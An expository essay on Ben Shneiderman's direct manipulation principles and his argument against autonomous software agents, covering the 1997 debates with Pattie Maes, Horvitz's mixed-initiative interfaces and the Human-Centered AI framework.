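# Shneiderman's direct manipulation principle as an argument against autonomous agents

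## What direct manipulation is

Direct manipulation is a style of computer interface in which people act on visible objects in quick, small, reversible steps and see the result of each step as they make it. A typical example is printing a document by dragging its icon onto a picture of a printer. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who founded the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, named the style in the early 1980s and set out its principles. He later used those principles to argue against software agents, first in two public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory in 1997, and from 2020 in a programme he calls Human-Centered AI.

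The systems Shneiderman hoped to replace ran on typed commands. To insert a line of text after line three, a user might have to type "I3" in one editor, "I 3" in another and "3I" in a third, and nothing about the task told them which. Shneiderman was using half a dozen text editors a week at the time, and found that the letter K kept a file in one and killed it in another. He called knowledge of such commands syntactic knowledge. It is arbitrary, people learn it by rote and soon forget it without practice, and little of it carries over to the next system. He used the term semantic knowledge for knowing what editing consists of (inserting, deleting, moving a sentence), which lasts and applies nearly everywhere. Direct manipulation was his name for interfaces that let people rely almost entirely on semantic knowledge.

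Shneiderman was using the term "direct manipulation" by May 1981, although he later said he coined it in 1982. In a short abstract titled *Direct manipulation* (Shneiderman, 1981), he ranked systems by how direct they were. Display editors were more direct than line editors, and filling in a form was more direct than typing tags and delimiters. The 1982 date appears in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), which contains excerpts from their debates, and in the University of Maryland's *About Ben Shneiderman*. Shneiderman wrote about the idea at greater length in the last part of a survey of interface design, *The future of interactive systems and the emergence of direct manipulation* (Shneiderman, 1982). He made the full case in August 1983 in *Direct Manipulation*, an article for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, where he went through a dozen or so existing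 systems whose users were unusually fond of them and asked what those systems had in common.

### The three principles

His wording shifted a little over the years. In 1997 Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, put it roughly like this:

1. The objects and actions of interest stay continuously in view.
2. Users work by physical actions, or by pressing labelled buttons, instead of by complex syntax.
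3. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object shows immediately.

(In 1983 he had written only of the "object" of interest, and had added a fourth entry about letting novices start with a few commands and pick up the rest in layers. That entry is gone from the later list.)

Keeping objects in view means the user has less to remember. One of the 1983 examples is a Honeywell control system for refineries, paper mills and power plants. The operator saw a coloured schematic of the plant, with red lines wherever a sensor reading was out of range, and pressed a numbered button for a closer look at the part with the problem. Shneiderman liked the design because operators didn't have to recall commands in an emergency that happened once a year. Replacing command syntax with physical actions also eliminates syntax errors.

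Mistakes matter less when people can easily reverse them. Shneiderman took this lesson from video games, where a player who moves the spaceship too far left can move it back without needing an error message. If every step is small, shows its effect at once and has a natural inverse, people can experiment, which Shneiderman expected would make them less anxious.

Most of the benefits Shneiderman claimed for direct manipulation concern learning and speed. Novices learn the basics from a demonstration, experts work fast, and occasional users remember how the system works. The exception is his 1983 claim that users gain confidence and mastery because they start the action themselves, feel in control and can predict how the system will respond. His later case against agents relies most on this claim, which is not among the six virtues that *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and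 Norman, 1985) quotes from his 1982 paper.

Users can predict what an action will do only if it has the same effect each time, and designers in 1983 could more or less take that for granted. Mishra (2026), in *When Direct Manipulation Becomes a Guess*, argues that designers lose this guarantee when they put a language model behind familiar controls. A small gesture may then change things all over a chart, repeating it later may give a different result, and "undo" may generate a new version instead of restoring the old one. Mishra reasons from examples, several of them from science-fiction films, and offers no user data. The point about undo hardly needs user data, though, because an operation is not reversible in Shneiderman's sense if undoing it only gives the user something similar to the earlier state.

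### The display editor and the car

The contrast between old and new interfaces was sharpest in text editing. A line editor showed one line at a time, which Shneiderman compared to seeing the world through a cardboard tube. The user had to type something like "UP 6" to move up the page, and had to issue another command to see the effect of a change. A display editor showed between 24 and 66 lines, laid out as they would print. The user moved a visible cursor to an error with arrow keys or a mouse, typed over it, and saw the surrounding text shift to fit. Backspacing fixed small mistakes, and many editors had an UNDO command for larger ones.

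As evidence that this was faster, Shneiderman cited a Stanford dissertation by Teresa Roberts, which he said showed that display editors cut overall performance time to half that of line editors. Roberts's figures show a somewhat smaller advantage. *Behavioral Aspects of Text Editors*, a 1981 survey by Embley and Nagy, reprints her mean times for a set of four editing tasks: 47 minutes with TECO and 42 with Wylbur, both command-driven editors, against 30 with NLS and 24 with a Wang word processor, both of which had full displays. The Wang took about half as long as TECO, but on average the display editors took about 60% as long as the command-driven ones. The difference was statistically significant, though Roberts had only four expert users, and differences between people accounted for about as much of the variation as differences between editors.

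Her results on learning fit the principle less well. As Whiteside, Archer and colleagues (1982) summarise them, TECO was significantly harder to learn than the other three editors, including Wylbur. So a bad command language may have mattered more for learning than the lack of a display.

Shneiderman's favourite example was driving a car. The driver sees the road through the windshield, turns the wheel left to go left, and corrects the turn as the scene changes. Shneiderman asked readers to imagine typing LEFT 30 DEGREES instead, and then typing another command to find out where the car was. He thought many office systems of the day worked at about that level.

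Driving a car illustrates visibility and physical action well, but it illustrates reversibility less well, since nobody can undo a collision. Each movement of the wheel is small, and a driver who is watching can see its effect early enough to correct it, so the steps need to be reversible only up to a point.

Interface design went largely the way Shneiderman hoped. His university's page connects the principle to the success of the Apple Macintosh and Microsoft Windows, and *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey on a different subject, still presents it as the accepted explanation for the success of graphical interfaces. But Hutchins and colleagues point out that Ivan Sutherland had a graphical drawing program, Sketchpad, working in 1963, and they attribute the twenty-year wait for wide use mainly to the price of hardware. Cheap computing power and good design arrived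 together, so it is hard to tell from commercial success how much each contributed.

Shneiderman acknowledged that direct manipulation has limits. Pictures do not automatically help users. In experiments he had run with colleagues, people who had a detailed flowchart understood, debugged and modified programs no better than people who had only the code. Users have to learn what an icon means, which can take as long as learning a word. A picture may also mislead users who grasp the analogy quickly but then draw the wrong conclusion about what the system permits. Icons also take up room, and an experienced user would rather have a list of fifty document names than ten icons with shortened names. He also said that the approach might not suit some complex applications and that each of its features still needed research; in 1983 the evidence for it was mostly the testimony of enthusiasts.

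### Why directness helps

Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman, then at the University of California, San Diego, thought the idea promising but complained that people had built attractive systems and listed their properties without explaining how those properties produced the feeling of directness. They proposed that an interface feels direct when using it takes little mental effort, and that the effort goes into crossing two gaps.

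The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person intends and the actions the system accepts. Suppose an analyst plots some data and sees two separate clusters of points. In the interface that Hutchins and colleagues imagine, the analyst circles one cluster and then treats it as a new data set. The action is nearly the same as the intention, which was "those ones there". An analyst who had to select the points by row number would first have to find the row numbers and then write the selection in the form the program accepted.

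The gulf of evaluation runs from the state of the system to the person's understanding of it, in particular whether the goal has been reached. Their example is an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. A gauge that shows only the current level provides the necessary information, but the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate in their head. A display that shows the rate itself removes that work.

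The two gulfs give Shneiderman's principles a common rationale. Replacing syntax with physical action narrows the gulf of execution, while continuous display and immediate feedback narrow the gulf of evaluation. Because each step is small, the user crosses both gulfs often but never has far to go. Hutchins and colleagues also describe a quality they call direct engagement. With a command language, the user converses with an intermediary about objects that are out of sight, whereas in direct manipulation the user seems to handle the objects directly. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that this is an illusion, which the designer has to create and maintain.

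They also give a reason to be cautious about the enthusiastic reports that Shneiderman had collected. One expert user of the text editor vi told them that deleting a word required only thinking "delete that word", at which the fingers typed "dw" and the word vanished. This seemed as direct as an interface could be, but "dw" is the kind of arbitrary code that direct manipulation was supposed to abolish. Practice had made it automatic to translate the intention into the command, but the gulf between the two was no narrower, and the user was crediting the editor for the user's own work. Some of Shneiderman's most enthusiastic users favored vi or EMACS, another editor with a great many commands, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about which features of the interface deserved the praise.

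Neither gulf covers users who do not know what they want to do. Hutchins and colleagues say that direct manipulation does not help someone who understands the task poorly. If the interface disappears, only the difficulties of the task remain. Later researchers have tried to address this. *A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy* (2026) includes the same two gulfs and a proposed third, which covers deciding what one wants to do.

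### Repetition, description and agents

The main reservation in the 1985 paper is about repetitive or abstract tasks. Pointing selects individual items, so someone who renames four hundred files by hand must repeat the same small action four hundred times. Hutchins and colleagues thought a script was usually better for repeated operations. They also noted that direct manipulation has trouble with variables and with distinguishing a picture of one thing from a picture of a whole class of things. "Every invoice that is more than a month late" is easy to say but hard to point at, especially if some of the invoices do not exist yet. They wrote that giving up conversation with the computer also means giving up descriptions, and that "there is great power in descriptions". They expected conventional programming languages to survive, which they did.

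Shneiderman's partial answer was to let people program by doing. In 1983 he counted as direct manipulation an industrial robot whose operator takes it by the "hand" and guides it through a paint job once, after which the computer repeats the motions automatically. By 1997 he had added the car radio, on which the driver tunes to a station and holds down a button to store it, and word processors that record a sequence of commands for later replay. In all of these examples, the machine automates the repetitive work, but a person has shown it exactly what to repeat and decides when it runs.

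Shneiderman was more doubtful about programs that guess what users want. Allen Cypher had built one called EAGER, which monitored people's actions in Apple's HyperCard. When it detected two similar sequences of actions, it displayed a small smiling cat and offered to carry out the remaining rounds. Cypher tested it on seven people, and Shneiderman found the results encouraging for the two tasks involved. But he thought the approach had proved hard to generalise, and he warned that users quickly come to distrust a system whose inferences are even occasionally wrong. He preferred to give people visual tools for stating what they wanted.

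EAGER asked before it acted, and its user was at the screen. But software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, often act on their own initiative and while the user does something else. In her debate with Shneiderman, Maes described an agent as a program that knows its user's habits and interests, uses that knowledge to take the initiative, runs for a long time, and adapts as those interests change. She compared it to a travel agent who buys a ticket based on what they know about the client's preferences. In a 1994 article, excerpted by Elon University in a collection of predictions, she complained that direct manipulation obliges the user to start every task and monitor every event. An agent relieves the user of both jobs, so the user may well be looking elsewhere when it acts.

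## The 1997 debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Shneiderman and Maes debated agents twice in 1997, first in January at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI 97) and then in March at CHI 97, a large conference on human-computer interaction held in Atlanta. The text they published that November is an edited record of the January session, and it covers the March debate mainly through a sidebar that Shneiderman wrote about a camera. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) contains two short position statements for the March debate. Jim Miller of Apple refereed, and the three of them promised the audience entertainment as well as serious discussion, so some of the sharper lines were probably for show. Shneiderman and Maes also knew each other's views well, having shared a panel at CHI '95 two years earlier, *Dealing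 With Complexity* (1995), subtitled "Uniting Agents and Direct Manipulation".

### Shneiderman's case

Shneiderman's doubts about EAGER's guesses extended to agents. Promoters of agents expected the computer to work out what people wanted by watching them, or to act on a loosely worded goal. Shneiderman thought intentions were hard to infer and vague requests seldom worked. Here too, he preferred to let people state what they wanted through a visual display.

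In January he showed the audience an example from his laboratory, FilmFinder, which drew each of about 1,500 films as a coloured dot, placed by year and popularity. Users moved a slider to remove films that were too long, or pressed a button to keep only dramas, and the display updated within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared.

The best numbers come from Williamson and Shneiderman's *The Dynamic HomeFinder*, which tested an earlier tool of the same kind for finding houses. Eighteen undergraduates searched 944 imaginary homes with sliders, with a commercial program called Q&A that accepted questions in English, and with printed lists. On one type of task, such as finding the cheapest house with at least five bedrooms, a garage and central air conditioning, they averaged 58 seconds with the sliders, 145 with Q&A and 125 on paper. This is decent evidence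 that sliders beat typed questions, at least those a program of the early 1990s could handle. It has little bearing on agents, because Q&A had no user model and never acted on its own initiative. The experiment also didn't test vague requests, since the students' questions were exact and had right answers.

Another display, built with a general-purpose version of FilmFinder, held the records of 4,700 young offenders. It plotted their ages against the number of days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many of the dots lay well above that. The display also showed some odd yellow lines, which the researchers at first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found a group of arrests for narcotics possession, all from one county on one day. Shneiderman said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the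 eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

He was probably right that nobody would have thought to ask for that cluster. But the example shows only that a good display helps people notice things. A program could also have found the cluster, since a search for records that share a date, a place and a charge isn't hard to write once someone has the idea. An audience member told Shneiderman that his visualisations seemed "entirely beside the point", because Maes also wanted the best displays she could get, and asked for examples of agents doing harm. Shneiderman replied that words like "smart" and "intelligent" led designers to leave out important things, but he named no agent that had harmed its user.

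His argument about surprise is more relevant. A system with a user model may change its behaviour as the user changes, for instance by switching to advanced menus when someone starts choosing items quickly. Shneiderman thought that even occasional surprises would put people off. They have to stop and find out what happened, they can't tell what will change next, and they may not know how to restore the old arrangement. The system could ask first, but that would also interrupt them. Advocates of adaptation pointed to video games, which speed up as the player improves. Shneiderman answered that games are a poor guide because people at work have goals outside the system. That seems fair, though in 1983 he had himself drawn a lesson from games about reversible actions.

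As evidence that people avoid unpredictable systems, Shneiderman mentioned pilots who disengage their autopilots and owners of video recorders who don't believe they can set the machines to record a future show. The pilots are the closest his case comes to evidence about agents, because an autopilot acts by itself. However, he cited no study. In a review of automation research from the same year, Parasuraman and Riley described operators who neglect automation, commonly because of false alarms, but also operators who rely on it so heavily that they fail to monitor it. Over-reliance doesn't fit Shneiderman's claim that people avoid unpredictable systems, although it gives him more reason to worry about responsibility.

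Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue. In a 1993 magazine column, he had described his collection of headlines, such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry", in which newspapers blamed the machine and left out the people who ran it. He feared that users would feel less responsible for failures if designers convinced them that the computer was intelligent. By 1997 he also had the more practical complaint that designers of agents rarely let users monitor what the agent was doing and gave little attention to showing them what the user model contained. In finance, medicine and the military, operators accept responsibility for their systems, so designers give them detailed feedback. He was disturbed that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents among its topics.

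He also objected to software that had a face or a personality. He thought it deceives users about what the machine can do and limits designers, who imitate a butler when they could build something no human assistant could match. He cited several failed products, including talking cars, chatty bank machines and Microsoft's BOB, which had cartoon characters as on-screen partners. Maes mostly agreed. She said few agents had a face and the most successful ones were "pretty much invisible". When Shneiderman quoted an older passage of hers about agents as living entities with animated expressions, she replied that it came from separate work on synthetic characters.

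Shneiderman also complained that the idea of an agent drew designers' attention away from the interface. A leading AI researcher, whom he didn't name, had told him that thirty years of work on automated planning had largely been wasted for this reason. Designers would deliver a planning system, and then users would ask to change parameters that the designers had given them no way to change. Shneiderman wanted designers to extend the control panel instead. His examples were cruise control in cars, style sheets in word processors, and scheduling software that runs a process at regular intervals or when some other process triggers it.

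### Maes's case

Maes argued mainly from overload. Twenty years earlier, she said, a computer held a limited number of files, each of them where its owner had put it, and nothing changed unless the owner changed it. By 1997 the screen was a window onto a network that nobody had organised and that changed all the time. The typical user had changed too, from a trained professional to someone who couldn't program a video recorder. (Both sides liked this example. Shneiderman took it to show that people avoid complicated automation, and Maes that they can't manage machines without help. A simpler explanation is that video recorders had bad interfaces.)

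People were using computers for more and more tasks, and Maes thought that past a certain workload they have no choice but to delegate. Professors who could do a task themselves still hand it to students. A better interface doesn't solve this problem, because it makes each task easier but still leaves the user to do it. Maes said that if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. People choosing a film likewise sometimes want to sit back and wait for a suggestion.

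Maes had few working agents to cite. CHI 97's *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), the press release for the March debate, described successful examples as very rare. Most of her examples came from her own laboratory. Henry Lieberman's Letizia monitored which web pages a person visited, extracted the common keywords, and looked ahead through the links on the current page. It might show someone who read a lot about scuba diving that a link on an entertainment site led to pages about diving in Florida. Firefly tracked people's tastes and recommended new films they hadn't thought to ask about.

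These agents are personalised, proactive, long-running and adaptive, as Maes's definition requires, and they make the inferences about users that Shneiderman distrusted. But when an agent guesses wrong, the user only glances at a dull page. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had deliberately worked on tasks where errors did little harm, because making agents that were always right would be very hard.

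Her Kasbah agents had more power, since they could close a deal. To sell a CD of U2's *The Joshua Tree*, the user tells an agent to ask for $12, to accept no less than $9 and to finish within two months. The user also chooses how hard the agent should bargain. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, explain how this worked in a version that they and Maes tested in October 1996. An "anxious" seller lowered its price in a straight line from the opening price to the minimum. A "cool-headed" seller followed a quadratic curve and a "greedy" one a cubic curve, both of which stay high for longer and then drop towards the deadline. If the discount grows with the cube of the time elapsed, a greedy agent's price for the CD, after a fraction *x* of the two months, is

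12 − 3*x*³ dollars.

Halfway through, the agent would still be asking for about $11.60, while an anxious agent would have dropped to $10.50. The agent looks for the highest bidder and sells as soon as that buyer will meet its current price. As Maes put it, the owner doesn't have to waste any time trying to make ten bucks.

The test took place at a one-day symposium and used play money. The 171 guests, many of them not technically inclined, created 625 agents, and 510 of these made deals. Some guests skipped talks to follow their agents. Guests also changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average. So they enjoyed delegating, but the test was a novelty and a game, and delegating can't have saved them much attention.

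Early users' reactions before the test are more revealing. They seemed uneasy about handing a sale to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict, so the team simplified the agents. Chavez and colleagues concluded that users' trust limited such agents more than AI technology did, and that users must be able to understand and control an agent's behaviour easily. These findings from Maes's own laboratory support Shneiderman's point about surprise.

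The simplification also affects how well Kasbah supports her case. The agent that sells the CD is long-running and takes the initiative, but it learns nothing about its owner and follows one of three price curves, chosen by its owner. With its two prices and deadline, it is close to the control panels that Shneiderman recommended. It had a little more personality than he would have liked, because users named their agents. For example, a pager message reporting the sale of a lunch pail was signed "James Bond".

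Maes thought critics were wrong to say that using an agent meant giving up all control. She compared it to telling a mechanic which part of her car to fix but not how, which she was happy to do if the result was more or less satisfactory and saved her time. She also responded to the charge that agents make people dumb, which she attributed more to the writer Jaron Lanier than to Shneiderman. She agreed that this was partly true, because someone who never repairs a car won't learn how, but she said it didn't matter as long as help was always available, and she would rather learn other things.

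The car example is persuasive about why people want to delegate but less so about control, because a mechanic is a trained person who can ask what the customer meant and is held responsible for a bad repair.

### Where they agreed

Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point on adaptation. He now distinguished the interface itself, which users want to be predictable and controllable, from what lies "below the table," where there might be useful adaptive algorithms such as Firefly's collaborative filtering, which draws on the tastes of many users. For example, when a driver turns the key and steps on the gas, the car goes, while a computer under the hood adjusts the engine for temperature and fuel mixture. Similarly, a user who saves a file can always get it back without knowing how the system allocated the disk space.

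Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and do not replace it. She added that users have to understand what an agent does and where its limits are, must never feel out of control, and should be able to bypass the agent. Shneiderman said he might have written her last slide himself, and congratulated "the new Pattie" on moving in his direction. Her position may have changed less suddenly than he suggested, since MIT Media Lab's *UI Design Issues Relevant to Agents*, a slide from a seminar she taught in autumn 1996, already had understanding and control at the top of its list.

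But the engine is an easy case for Shneiderman, because its computer adapts to keep the pedal's effect the same on cold and warm mornings, whereas Firefly adapts to change what the user sees. When an algorithm's purpose is to change what appears on the screen, designers can't hide it, and can at most help users understand why the change happened. As a compromise that avoids some of this difficulty, Maes suggested a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlights the areas it predicts the user will like. Every film stays where it was, and users can ignore the highlighting.

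### What still divided them

Maes thought much of the disagreement came from working on different problems. She said Shneiderman's users were professionals with well-organised data, whereas hers had little training and might spend a couple of hours a week on the web, which was ill-structured and always changing. She was right about the data, since FilmFinder works because every film has a year, a length and a popularity score, and the web had no such axes. Her description of Shneiderman's users was less accurate, because the students who searched for houses were novices who spent between two and ten minutes trying out each interface.

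They also differed over who is responsible for what an agent does. Maes agreed with Shneiderman that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she couldn't see why the problem was specific to agents rather than software in general. She had been less careful in her written statement for March, where she looked forward to people no longer exercising complete control "(and taking responsibility for every move the computer makes)".

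The Kasbah experiment suggests that agents do add something to the problem. An agent's offer was binding, and some participants found that their agents had bought more than they could pay for. A few had misunderstood how the agents bargained, and others hadn't sold their own goods fast enough or didn't think play money mattered. Each agent kept within its own price limit, but none had information about what the owner's other agents were spending. Someone haggling in person at least knows how much money they have. For a longer trial at MIT, Chavez and colleagues were preparing a way for users to report people who backed out of their agents' deals, which would in effect hold the owner responsible.

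Shneiderman held that either programmers or operators cause computer failures. A story in his sidebar shows how hard it can be to divide the blame between them. At CHI 97, Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph the event, and most of the pictures came out blurred. The camera focuses on whatever is in the centre of the frame, and Wexelblat had centred it on a background poster. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera. He thought Wexelblat might share it as the user, and that the manufacturer might too, because the design gave too little feedback.

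The last questioner in January asked Shneiderman how much autonomous behaviour direct manipulation allows, and suggested that anything unexpected from the system was already a step towards agents. Shneiderman said he favoured more automation as long as users kept their sense of control and their responsibility. He admitted that he was "sort of not answering" the question because he didn't want to use the questioner's language. The questioner asked what, in that case, he disliked about agents, and Shneiderman went back to the neglect of the interface and the limits on designers' imagination.

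Shneiderman's examples imply a better answer than the one he gave. The control panels he admired included scheduling software that starts a process with nobody watching, so he can't have objected to machines acting unattended. He seems to have required that the user specify beforehand what the machine will do. By that test, the Kasbah seller with its $9 minimum is acceptable and Letizia, which guesses, is not. Yet a bad guess from Letizia does almost no harm, while a bad sale loses money.

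## Two attempts to combine automation with user control

Maes had deliberately picked tasks where a wrong guess did little harm. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out how a system could take that harm into account before each action. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), he cites the debate between Maes and Shneiderman and tries to combine their approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system may start an action, under rules that account for the harm an error could do.

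### LookOut

Horvitz tried out his ideas in LookOut, a program that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook and helped people schedule meetings. When someone opened an email, LookOut scanned the text and estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning by recording which messages led its user to open the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct and had to save.

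Several of Horvitz's twelve principles concern what should happen when the system is unsure or wrong. One is to do less but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out a day and time from an email, it showed the most likely week and let the user choose. Another is to make the service easy to start and stop, so LookOut always had an icon to click. Cautious users could leave it in manual mode and have it put a red tick on the icon whenever it would have acted. They could then judge its guesses before relying on them, which partly addresses Shneiderman's worry about surprises. He would have been less happy with the mode in which an animated character, whose manners Horvitz compared to those of a "courteous butler", asked questions aloud.

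### When a system should act

Horvitz compared four outcomes: the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Let *B* be the benefit of a wanted action, meaning how much better off the user is than if the system had done nothing. Let *C* be the cost of an unwanted action, again compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, acting is better on average when

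*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Collecting the terms in *p* on one side gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wanted action has a benefit of 1 and an unwanted one does harm of 9. The system should then act only if the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.9. If an easy undo reduces the harm to 1, the threshold falls to 0.5.

Horvitz doesn't analyze undo, but his graphs show the threshold falling as mistakes become less harmful, and undo is an obvious way to make them less harmful. So reversibility, which Shneiderman had valued for letting people experiment, also widens the range of tasks they can sensibly delegate. But the user has to notice the mistake in time, which is harder for someone who has delegated a task in order to stop watching it.

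The rule also explains why Letizia could guess freely, while an agent that spends money needs much better evidence of what its owner wants.

The system can also ask the user first. Suppose, for illustration, that a question causes a loss of 0.1 whether or not the user wants the service, and that an unwanted action still causes a loss of 9. The system should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the service is below 0.1, ask if it is between 0.1 and about 0.99, and act alone only above that. Without the option of asking, the threshold for acting alone was 0.9. But if an unwanted action causes a loss of only 1 and interrupting a busy user causes a loss of 0.5, asking is never the best choice.

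This approach depends on having the right numbers. LookOut came with default values, and users could enter their own or simply set the two thresholds. Few people could say how many unwanted calendars they would accept to get one they wanted, so setting the thresholds directly was probably more practical. The probability is also just the system's estimate, and an overconfident system will act when it shouldn't. Horvitz gave no figures for how often LookOut guessed right or how much time it saved. LookOut was also a low-risk test, since the worst it could do was interrupt someone or open an unwanted window.

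The rule has had more lasting influence than the program. Mutlu still presented the paper as the foundational framework for proactive systems in course slides from spring 2026. But the formula has no term for who is responsible for a bad action, which was Shneiderman's main concern in 1997.

### From one axis to two

Shneiderman returned to the subject of responsibility in Human-Centered AI, which he set out in papers from 2020 and a book in 2022. He criticized the ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

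Each step up the scale takes some control away from the person. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this had persuaded designers that more automation must always mean less human control. He admitted that his own textbook had repeated the idea. He proposed two separate axes, one for automation and one for human control, and urged designers to aim high on both for complex, poorly understood tasks. His examples included four ways of giving a hospital patient pain relief:

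| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within safety limits. | A digital camera. The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine works out a suitable dose. |
| **Low human control** | A clock, a mousetrap, a land mine. A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine. | An airbag, a pacemaker. The machine chooses doses from the time of day and sensor readings. |

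Shneiderman didn't want everything in the top right. People ride bicycles and play the piano for the satisfaction of doing it themselves. He accepted full computer control where a response must come faster than any person can give it, as with airbags and anti-lock brakes, provided that designers test the device extensively and monitor it in use. His 2020 list of such cases included defensive weapons. A year later, in an article for *Issues in Science and Technology* that opens with his debates with Maes, he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong.

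He also warned against excess in both directions. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so he approved of interlocks, such as the one that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the plane is on the ground. His main example of excessive automation was the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. A system called MCAS could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

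The pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, and it relied on a single sensor. With a second sensor, a page in the manual and some training, the same amount of automation would have been much less dangerous, so "excessive automation" isn't quite the right name for the problem. The case is better evidence for Shneiderman's older demand that users be able to see and predict what a system does.

### Supertools and other metaphors

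In the book, Shneiderman turned his objection to agents into four pairs of metaphors, each contrasting one that he thought misled designers with one that he preferred. He wanted supertools instead of intelligent agents, meaning powerful automation that extends a person's abilities and leaves the person responsible. He proposed tele-bots, which people operate from a distance, instead of robot teammates. He preferred control centers, where people supervise the machines and can consult an audit trail after a failure, to assured autonomy, whose advocates hope to guarantee that a machine will behave well on its own. He thought active appliances, such as ovens and thermostats, were a better goal than social robots that look and converse like humans.

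The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) noted in its *Book Review* (2022) that these pairs overlap considerably. An example from the 2021 article shows most clearly how the pairs affect design. Conventional AI research might produce a home robot that clears an older person's table and carries the plates to the dishwasher. Shneiderman would build a small dishwasher into the dinner table so the person could slide the plates in.

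### Whether the axes are independent

The grid's horizontal axis is ambiguous because Shneiderman often wrote "automation/autonomy", as though the two were the same. If the axis measures how much work the machine does, moving along it need not reduce the user's control. A thermostat switches the heating on and off all day, and the resident gets a steadier temperature than they could manage by hand. But if the axis measures how many choices the machine makes for itself, there is still a trade-off between automation and control, because the person no longer makes those choices.

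The camera involves both kinds of automation. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022), Shneiderman explained that the user chooses the composition, zoom and moment, and is usually happy to let the camera handle the aperture, colour balance and focus. So the user controls the picture as a whole but gives up control over parts of it. When the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, a knowledgeable user can tap the screen to correct it, but the user is then choosing the focus instead of leaving it to the camera.

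Shneiderman's pain-relief designs have the same feature. In the less automated design, the patient controls the size of the dose, within limits. In the design Shneiderman recommends, the machine chooses the dose. This may well be safer, but it gives the patient less say, even though Shneiderman places both designs high on human control.

Shneiderman's own account in 2022 was more detailed than the grid. He split driving into tasks, each with a different balance of human and computer control. People mostly choose the route, the car can largely park itself, and a person should take over completely when emergency vehicles are on the road. He also described control over different time frames. NASA's Mars rovers avoid obstacles by themselves, while controllers on Earth decide where they should go. This is close to using the old scale separately for each decision, and it is probably more useful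 to a designer than a single point on a grid.

Shneiderman acknowledged in 2020 that researchers still needed objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, designers can put almost any product in the grid's top right corner. The grid does show that automation can give people more control over a result when the machine takes over choices they don't care about and they can take those choices back.

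### Critics and defenders of teammates

The HFES reviewer liked the book but found it repetitive and wanted more of the recent research on human factors, a field that had been making many of the same points for 40 years. The reviewer also thought some later chapters, such as those on accident investigation, had little to do with AI in particular.

The philosopher Gloria Andrada raised a more serious objection in *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. She agreed that good interfaces matter for control but doubted that doing more with a tool always amplifies a person's abilities. The person may instead have outsourced the ability, and she cited growing evidence that satellite navigation can harm people's sense of direction. She also questioned whether every culture values self-efficacy and autonomy as highly as Shneiderman does. He had conceded part of her main point in 2020, when his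 list of remaining difficult questions included the loss of skills that people may need when automation fails. Supertools have this problem as much as agents do, because drivers who choose every destination themselves can still forget how to navigate.

The longest-running argument is over whether to treat machines as teammates. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reports that critics of Shneiderman's side say it confuses a machine that is a teammate of humans with one that is like a human teammate, and that its usual examples (cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots) are too simple. The Mars rovers are a partial answer to the second complaint, since they do complex work far from their controllers.

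Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, raised the other complaint in *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), an online discussion McCarthy started. She said a machine teammate need not be in control or resemble a human, and might be better thought of as a member of another species. Others in the field often compare such machines to search dogs. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) also addresses the worry about losing control, and insists that humans stay in charge of the team.

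Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because, as McCarthy quotes him, it seems to encourage designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers are distinctively good at. He also thinks it obscures who is responsible. If Cooke's teammate takes orders and doesn't imitate people, it is hard to see how it differs from a supertool, and the dispute is then about how the word affects designers and users.

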